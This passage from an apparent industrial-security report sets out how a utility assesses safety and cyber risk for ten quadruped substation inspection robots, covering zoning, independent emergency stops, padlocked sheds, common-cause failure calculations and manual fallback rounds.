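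| An intruder walks a robot into a technician | 1 | 5 | 5 | None | 5 |

The company therefore encrypts the storage and accepts the other risks. The table treats the ten robots as unconnected and omits the live equipment and the emergency stop, though each score is easy to defend on its own. Malware gets an impact of only 2 because nine robots would remain, and the collision gets a likelihood of 1 because nobody has recorded one.

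### What the robots have to do, and where

A better assessment starts with the job, because the company can remove any ability the robots don't need for it. These robots have to walk, take pictures and return to the shed, but they don't have to climb stairs, obey speech or enter buildings. The company turns off the voice interface and restricts the robots to the shed and marked walkways that no technician would need as an escape route. It also schedules their rounds for times when nobody is in the yard.

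The robot at Sandy Pond works inside a five-storey hall that converts direct current at 450,000 volts, and it may not come within nine feet (2.7 metres) of live equipment or ten inches of the walls. National Grid first tested whether the electric field would disrupt the robot and whether the robot would disrupt the equipment. These are good precautions against accidents, but a robot's own software normally enforces such distance limits, and an intruder who controls that software can remove them.

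### The worst outcomes come before the likelihoods

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method for critical infrastructure called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. A team first picks the events the organisation could not tolerate, then maps the systems those events depend on and works out what an attacker would need to know and do. Finally, the team changes the equipment or the procedures so that the attack can't cause the event, or at least staff notice sooner and recover faster.

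*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and can afford the necessary engineers and tools. The team therefore does not consider likelihood in the early steps. In the IT table, the collision came last only because its likelihood score was 1.

For the ten robots, the company lists four outcomes it won't tolerate:

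1. A robot kills or seriously injures someone.
2. A robot damages equipment or cuts off customers' power.
3. A dangerous fault goes unnoticed because a reading is false or missing.
4. Every robot stops at once, and nobody is ready to do the inspections.

The method also includes an example severity score, which works badly for the first outcome. The team rates an event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on each of six criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and divides the total by 70, the maximum. The table applies the published weights to two robot events, using ratings chosen for this example, and to a turbine failure that Freeman and colleagues scored.

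| Criterion (weight) | Robot kills a technician, power stays on | Intruder disables all ten robots, nobody hurt | Turbine loses its oil and is wrecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected (3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Length of outage (3) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Breadth of attack (3) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Confidence in the repaired system (2) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Safety (2) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost (1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Score | 20/70 = 29% | 28/70 = 40% | 38/70 = 54% |

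A death scores lowest, and raising the weight for safety to 3, the top of the usual scale, doesn't change the order. The method's designers were thinking of power cuts. They tell each organisation to choose its own criteria, so the company keeps the method and adds a rule that any event with a safety rating of 5 goes forward whatever its total.

### How accidents, attacks and model errors lead to the same harm

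The company now needs to know how each outcome could happen. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, propose STPA-Sec, which extends an existing safety analysis method to deliberate attacks. It focuses on the weakness in the system that lets a threat cause a loss, rather than on the threat itself. The analysis needs security staff, operations staff and people who know the equipment in the same team.

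| Outcome | Accident | Attack | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is hurt | The robot slips on ice beside a technician | An intruder steers it into the technician | The vision model misses a technician who is kneeling |
| Equipment is damaged | The robot loses its position and walks into a control cabinet | An intruder changes the map | The model mistakes a cable for a shadow and the robot trips on it |
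| A fault goes unnoticed | Dirt covers the lens | An intruder replays last week's images | The model reads 95°C as 65°C |
| The whole fleet stops | A faulty update reaches every robot | Malware spreads between robots | A new model version rejects every route |

The team then draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A supervisor in the control room chooses a route, the fleet server sends it to a robot, and the robot's computer moves the legs. The robot's position and images return along the same path. For every command, the team asks what would happen if it were given when it shouldn't be, not given at all, given too early or too late, or ended too soon.

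The stop command can go wrong in several ways. An intruder could stop a robot in a gateway that people need to get through in an emergency. An operator might be unable to stop it because an intruder has taken over the session, as the Vision 60 flaws allowed. A login screen could delay the command. The robot could also come out of the stop and stand up while a technician is bending over it.

Applying the same questions to people reveals a hazard that would not appear in a list of software flaws or mechanical faults. The supervisor lets technicians into the yard when the screen shows both robots in the shed, but a frozen display, a software bug or an intruder could make the screen wrong. The company has to stop relying on the screen when it lets people in, whichever cause is most likely.

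### Zones and the links between them

The company divides its systems into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, to limit how far an intruder can get. Conduits are groups of communication channels that connect zones and have their own security requirements. The main standard for this is IEC 62443-3-2, which ISA publishes in the United States as *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 3-2* (2020) and which European standards bodies adopted without changes. For each zone and conduit, the company assesses the risk, sets a target security level, and compares the remaining risk with the level it has decided it can tolerate.

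The standard has separate steps for separating business systems, safety equipment, wireless devices, devices that connect only temporarily, and devices that connect through outside networks. A robot that takes updates from its maker over the internet is wireless and externally connected, and it may carry safety equipment, so it doesn't fit into one zone. A stop controller bolted to the robot's back belongs in a different zone from the main computer a few centimetres away.

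The company defines six zones: the grid control network, the robots, the stop system, the fleet server, the office network and the maker. It permits only the following links between them.

| Link | What may pass |
|---|---|
| Fleet server to robot | The number of an approved route, and updates that staff have tested |
| Robot to fleet server | Images, position and status |
| Fleet server to office | Inspection reports, in one direction only |
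| Maker to fleet server | Signed updates, which staff fetch themselves |
| Stop transmitter to stop controller | A stop command and a regular "still connected" signal |
| Robot to grid control network | Nothing |
| Robot to robot | Nothing |

The last row is easy to forget because a link between two robots needs no cable. Two robots in the same shed with Bluetooth on are linked, even if the drawing does not show it. The company turns Bluetooth off in the settings and, if the maker agrees, also removes or disconnects the radio, because an intruder with root access can turn Bluetooth back on in the settings.

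The standard's definition of a conduit also covers only communication channels, so it misses a robot that leans on a switch or films a password through a window. The company therefore draws the walking routes on the same plan, as suggested earlier for American grid operators, and includes everything a robot could reach if it left its route. One walkway passes the control building's windows, and moving it costs less than protecting a year of images that show the operators' screens.

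The finished plan would be valuable to an attacker. Freeman and colleagues warn that collecting such details in one place can give an attacker an insider's knowledge, so the company restricts who can open the file and keeps it off the fleet server.

### Safeguards that still work after a takeover

Freeman and colleagues illustrate the strongest kind of safeguard with a storage tank filled by a computer-controlled pump. An intruder who takes over the computer could try to make the tank overflow, but a separate float switch cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high, whatever commands the computer sends. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* likewise favours engineering changes that limit or eliminate the consequences of an attack.

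The equivalent safeguard against injuries is a padlock on the robots' shed. Before anyone enters the yard, a technician looks inside to check that both robots are there, locks the door and keeps the key until everyone has left. Electricians use personal padlocks in the same way, so that nobody can switch on a circuit while a colleague is working on it. The padlock protects against an intruder, a bug or a frozen screen, provided the door can withstand a robot pushing against it. It doesn't help firefighters who arrive while a robot is on its round, so they need a way to stop the robot remotely from the gate.

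The separate stop controller described earlier does this. It makes the robot sit and then cuts the power. The company fits each robot with a controller that has its own radio and battery. A button at the gate operates it without using the fleet server.

Fences protect equipment better than a boundary on the robot's map does. A robot that can climb steps can also climb a low kerb, but metre-high steel mesh around the control cabinets should stop a quadruped of this size. The company tests this by driving a robot at the mesh. The robots also have no arm, which is a safeguard because software can't add one.

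False readings need a different solution. Large transformers usually have their own temperature sensors and alarms, and the company keeps these independent of the robots, even though the robots seem to make them redundant. Each week, a technician also reads a random 20 of a substation's 60 gauges and compares the results with the robots' readings. If an intruder had falsified six gauges, the sample would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. If the intruder had falsified only one, the chance would be 33% in any week, and the technician would need three weeks on average to find it. That is too slow for a transformer about to fail, so the independent alarm matters more than the spot checks.

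What a robot should do when it loses its radio link depends on where it is. *Research & Technical Content*, from the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes tests in which a Spot walks back to its dock after a lost link or a low battery. This makes sense in Sandy Pond's converter hall, where people can't go in to fetch a robot while the equipment is live. In an open yard, a robot that might be under someone else's control should sit down and wait. The ten robots work in open yards, so the company chooses to have them sit.

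### When a security check delays the stop

Security staff would normally require a login for any command that can disable a machine. But if an operator needs eight seconds to type a password, a robot walking at 1.6 metres per second travels about 13 metres before it can be stopped. Safety staff would prefer a large red button that anyone can press, but if the robot accepted a stop signal from any transmitter, a stranger could make it fall at any time.

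The company can largely satisfy both demands by authenticating the transmitter rather than the person pressing the button. The gate button and the stop controller share a secret key, and the controller checks each message automatically. If the check takes 50 milliseconds, the robot moves 8 centimetres in that time. Anyone who can reach the button can stop the robot, but restarting it requires a login and someone who can see the robot.

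This creates a new risk that the controller could reject a genuine stop command if the key expires or the two devices lose synchronisation. The company therefore has the button send a valid "still connected" message every half-second, and the controller stops the robot when these messages cease. An expired key or lost synchronisation then stops the robot instead of leaving it unstoppable. However, anyone with a radio jammer can also halt an inspection round. The company accepts this in an empty yard without stairs, but would need a different solution for a robot on a staircase or in an escape route.

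Updates cause a similar disagreement. The security team wants to fix a dangerous flaw the same day, while the safety team wants to repeat the stop tests first. Keeping the robots locked in their sheds until the tests are finished satisfies both teams, but the company must be able to do without the robots for a few days.

### The chance of losing all ten robots

The IT assessment assumed that nine robots would remain if one failed. The beta-factor model, which engineers use for backup equipment, tests that assumption. Let *p* be the chance that a particular robot is out of action on a given day, and *n* the number of robots. The factor *β* is the share of *p* that comes from causes that disable every robot together. The chance that all of them are out is then

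P(all fail) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)^*n*

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate breakdowns that happen to coincide. The results below are for ten robots and *p* = 0.02.

| *β* | Calculation | Chance that all ten are out | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02^10 | 0.00000000000000001 | One day in 100,000 trillion |
| 0.1 | 0.002 + 0.018^10 | 0.002 | One day in 500 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | One day in 50 |

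If a tenth of the failures are shared, the company should expect all ten robots to fail on the same day about every 16 months, whereas it will never see such a day if every failure is independent. Buying more robots of the same model hardly helps. With *β* = 0.1, the chance of losing the whole fleet on a given day is 0.0023 for two robots and 0.0020 for ten. If technicians could do the essential rounds on 95% of the days when the fleet is out, the chance of having neither robots nor technicians would fall to 0.0001, or one day in 27 years.

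A flaw that spreads by radio pushes *β* towards 1 because each successful attack leads to others. Suppose worn parts and flat batteries account for 0.018 of *p* and hijacking for 0.002. Then *β* is 0 if a hijacking stays on one robot and 0.1 if each one spreads through the fleet. If somebody publishes a working attack that spreads this way and the daily chance of a hijacking rises to 0.18, *p* is about 0.2, *β* is about 0.9 and the chance of losing all ten robots on a given day is 18%. Mechanical failures are still independent, but they no longer account for most of the risk.

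Within one shed, *β* for an attack that spreads over Bluetooth is probably close to 1. Bluetooth wouldn't carry the infection between substations many kilometres apart, but it could reach other sites through a shared servicing workshop, a technician's laptop or the fleet server. The company can lower *β* by servicing one site's robots at a time and giving each site its own passwords. The maker's design also matters. Sabouri contrasts Spot, which has separate cryptographic keys for each robot, with Unitree models that shared credentials across the fleet. Separate keys limit the damage from one stolen key, but not from a bug in software that all the robots run.

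The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. A real attack might disable only six. The company also cannot look up a suitable *β* for attacks, because the method in the functional-safety guidelines of IEC 61508-6 covers only hardware-related common-cause failures (IEC, 2010). The value is therefore a judgement, and it is better to try several than to rely on one.

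Even so, the calculation corrects the expensive mistake of standardising on one supplier, which companies like to do because it makes training and repairs simpler. Freeman and colleagues warn that after an attack on a common device, replacement could be extremely slow, and perhaps impossible with the available staff. They also describe malware that spreads from one smart electricity meter to the next and disconnects customers. A fleet of identical robots has the same weakness, with the added risk that compromised robots can move around.

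### Withdrawing the fleet and inspecting by hand

Recorded Future recommends a plan for "emergency robot removal" and assigns it to the operations manager. The company's plan names four triggers: a command nobody can account for, unexplained stops at two sites on the same day, a warning from the maker, and a published attack with no fix. The duty manager can act on any of them without waiting for proof.

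| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | Keep people out of the yards and use the separate stop on every robot |
| First hour | Disconnect the fleet server from other networks and save its logs |
| First day | Collect the robots and remove their batteries, apart from one kept running for investigators |
| First two days | Read by hand every gauge that could reveal a dangerous fault |
| First week | Start regular manual rounds |
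| Before any robot returns | Find the cause, reinstall the software and repeat the stop tests |

Staff shouldn't tell the robots to walk back, because an intruder may control what they do on the way. One robot stays switched on for investigators, because switching a computer off can erase traces of an attack. That robot needs a locked room that blocks radio signals. The second day's readings matter because the robots' recent images may be false, so the company can't assume that everything was fine until the robots were withdrawn.

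Suppose a manual round takes two technicians four hours, including travel, or eight hours of labour. The robots complete 70 rounds a week, so doing them all manually would take 560 hours, or 16 technicians working 35 hours each. The company can't spare that many, so it decides that each substation needs at least two rounds a week, which takes 80 hours in total, and makes sure it can release three trained technicians. Once a year, each substation goes without its robots for a week to keep the technicians in practice. The company also uses the exercise to learn how much withdrawing the robots would cost, a figure Recorded Future advises companies to know before anyone discovers a flaw.

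Sandy Pond would need a different plan. Before the robot arrived, National Grid had to shut down the converter hall for inspections, and restarting it could take hours. IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics’ Robot Dog Joins National Grid Workforce* reports that workers could typically inspect only occasionally, during scheduled downtime. Fixed cameras would therefore be a better backup there than a list of technicians. National Grid had a second Spot in reserve, which could replace one with a broken leg, but a flaw in Spot's software could affect both robots.

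### Acceptance, monitoring and reassessment

ISA makes the asset owner's approval the final step of the assessment. For these robots, the director responsible for the substations should give that approval, because an IT manager has no authority to close a yard or release technicians. The director receives the results of both assessments and written advice from the safety and security managers.

| Subject | Assessed as IT assets | Full assessment |
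|---|---|---|
| A robot hits a technician | Risk of 5, accepted | Not accepted; staff lock the robots away before entering the yard |
| A false gauge reading | Risk of 6, accepted | Accepted only with independent alarms and weekly checks |
| Loss of robots | Risk of 6, accepted because nine remain | All ten may fail together, so three technicians stay available |
| Stolen images | Encrypted storage | Encrypted storage, and a route away from the windows |
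| Bluetooth | Not listed | Radio disconnected, or turned off if the maker refuses |
| Emergency stop | Not listed | Separate controller, with a button at the gate |
| Damage to equipment | Not listed | Steel mesh and robots without arms |
| Main expense | Encryption | Stop controllers, fencing and technicians' time |

The director accepts in writing the risks that a jammer can interrupt a round, an intruder might obtain pictures of the yard, and firefighters may have to press a button before they go in. The company shouldn't assume that insurance will pay for the rest, given the exclusions described earlier. If it can't get the stop controllers or enough test evidence from the maker, it keeps the robots in their sheds.

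Afterwards, staff test every robot's stop once a month. That gives 120 tests a year. If all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%, by the rule of three. Staff also watch how much data each robot sends and investigate every unexplained stop as a possible attack. When someone publishes a new flaw, staff rescore it with the CVSS safety values, as in the Vision 60 example.

The company repeats the assessment every year, and sooner if any of its assumptions change, such as when the robots get a new route or a different AI model, or when the company decides to let technicians work during the robots' rounds. Adding an arm would mean starting again from the list of outcomes, because a robot that can open a cabinet could cut off a town's electricity.

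### Whether ordinary OT practice already does this

An experienced OT engineer might say, largely correctly, that none of this is new and that the assessment needed no method invented for robots. Zones, independent protection and padlocks are standard in the industry. A company with a good OT team should make that team responsible for the robots, and would gain little from buying a special framework. Most of what Surve and colleagues found missing from industrial security models fitted into the existing methods here once somebody thought to add it.

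The objection is weaker as a description of what companies do with robots today. In one example of careful practice, EPRI worked with American utilities to list 63 features that software for substation robots might need, including encryption and stronger logins, and the utilities rated 25 of them as high priority. EPRI's three-day test plan, for a site with a 138,000-volt yard, includes an emergency stop and a deliberate network fault while the yard is live. Cybersecurity is in the last item on the last day, when the supplier demonstrates "user permissions, and others if available". The plan does not require anyone to show that the emergency stop works after an intruder has taken over the robot.

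Eleven software suppliers rated their own products against the list, and their weighted cybersecurity scores ranged from 55.5 to 93. A utility could therefore get much less protection from one robot package than from another. Because the suppliers rated themselves, the real differences could be larger or smaller.

An OT team that followed its usual routine would probably find the network links and test the stop function. It might miss the walking routes, the radio link inside the shed and the supervisor's reliance on a screen, because it is used to assessing fixed equipment such as transformers. It could also rank a death below an equipment failure if it copied the example weights. These gaps take a few days to fix, which supports extending OT practice rather than replacing it.

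### Whether the lack of recorded attacks matters

The other common objection, that nobody has attacked a robot at a substation, seems consistent with the public record. In 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major attack on a humanoid, and the cases Recorded Future collected in 2026 are mostly researchers' demonstrations. In the closest real incident it found, a hacker shouted obscenities and racial slurs through Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in people's homes. Recorded Future predicts that a major physical incident involving a robot is "almost certain" within ten years, but it sells threat intelligence and gives no calculation.

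The lack of known attacks is some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose quadrupeds had worked at power sites for 5,000 robot-years without an attack. By the rule of three, we could be 95% confident that the rate was at most 3 in 5,000 per robot each year, or 0.6% a year for a fleet of ten. Many companies would accept that risk, but the calculation assumes that owners would have noticed and disclosed any attack, and that attackers will behave as they have in the past.

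The power industry has seen how quickly such a record can end. Before December 2015, no publicly confirmed cyberattack had cut off customers' electricity. That month, intruders did so in Ukraine, and according to Freeman and colleagues, none of the affected companies had detected them before the power went out.

The company doesn't have to settle how likely an attack is to justify most of the safeguards chosen here. The padlock, the mesh, the gate button and the independent alarms also protect against ice, bugs and misread gauges, so they would probably be worth having even if nobody ever attacked a robot. The likelihood of an attack matters more for expensive measures that have few other benefits, such as buying half the fleet from a second maker. On the present evidence, a company with ten inspection robots could reasonably decide against a second maker and keep three technicians who know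 the inspection rounds.
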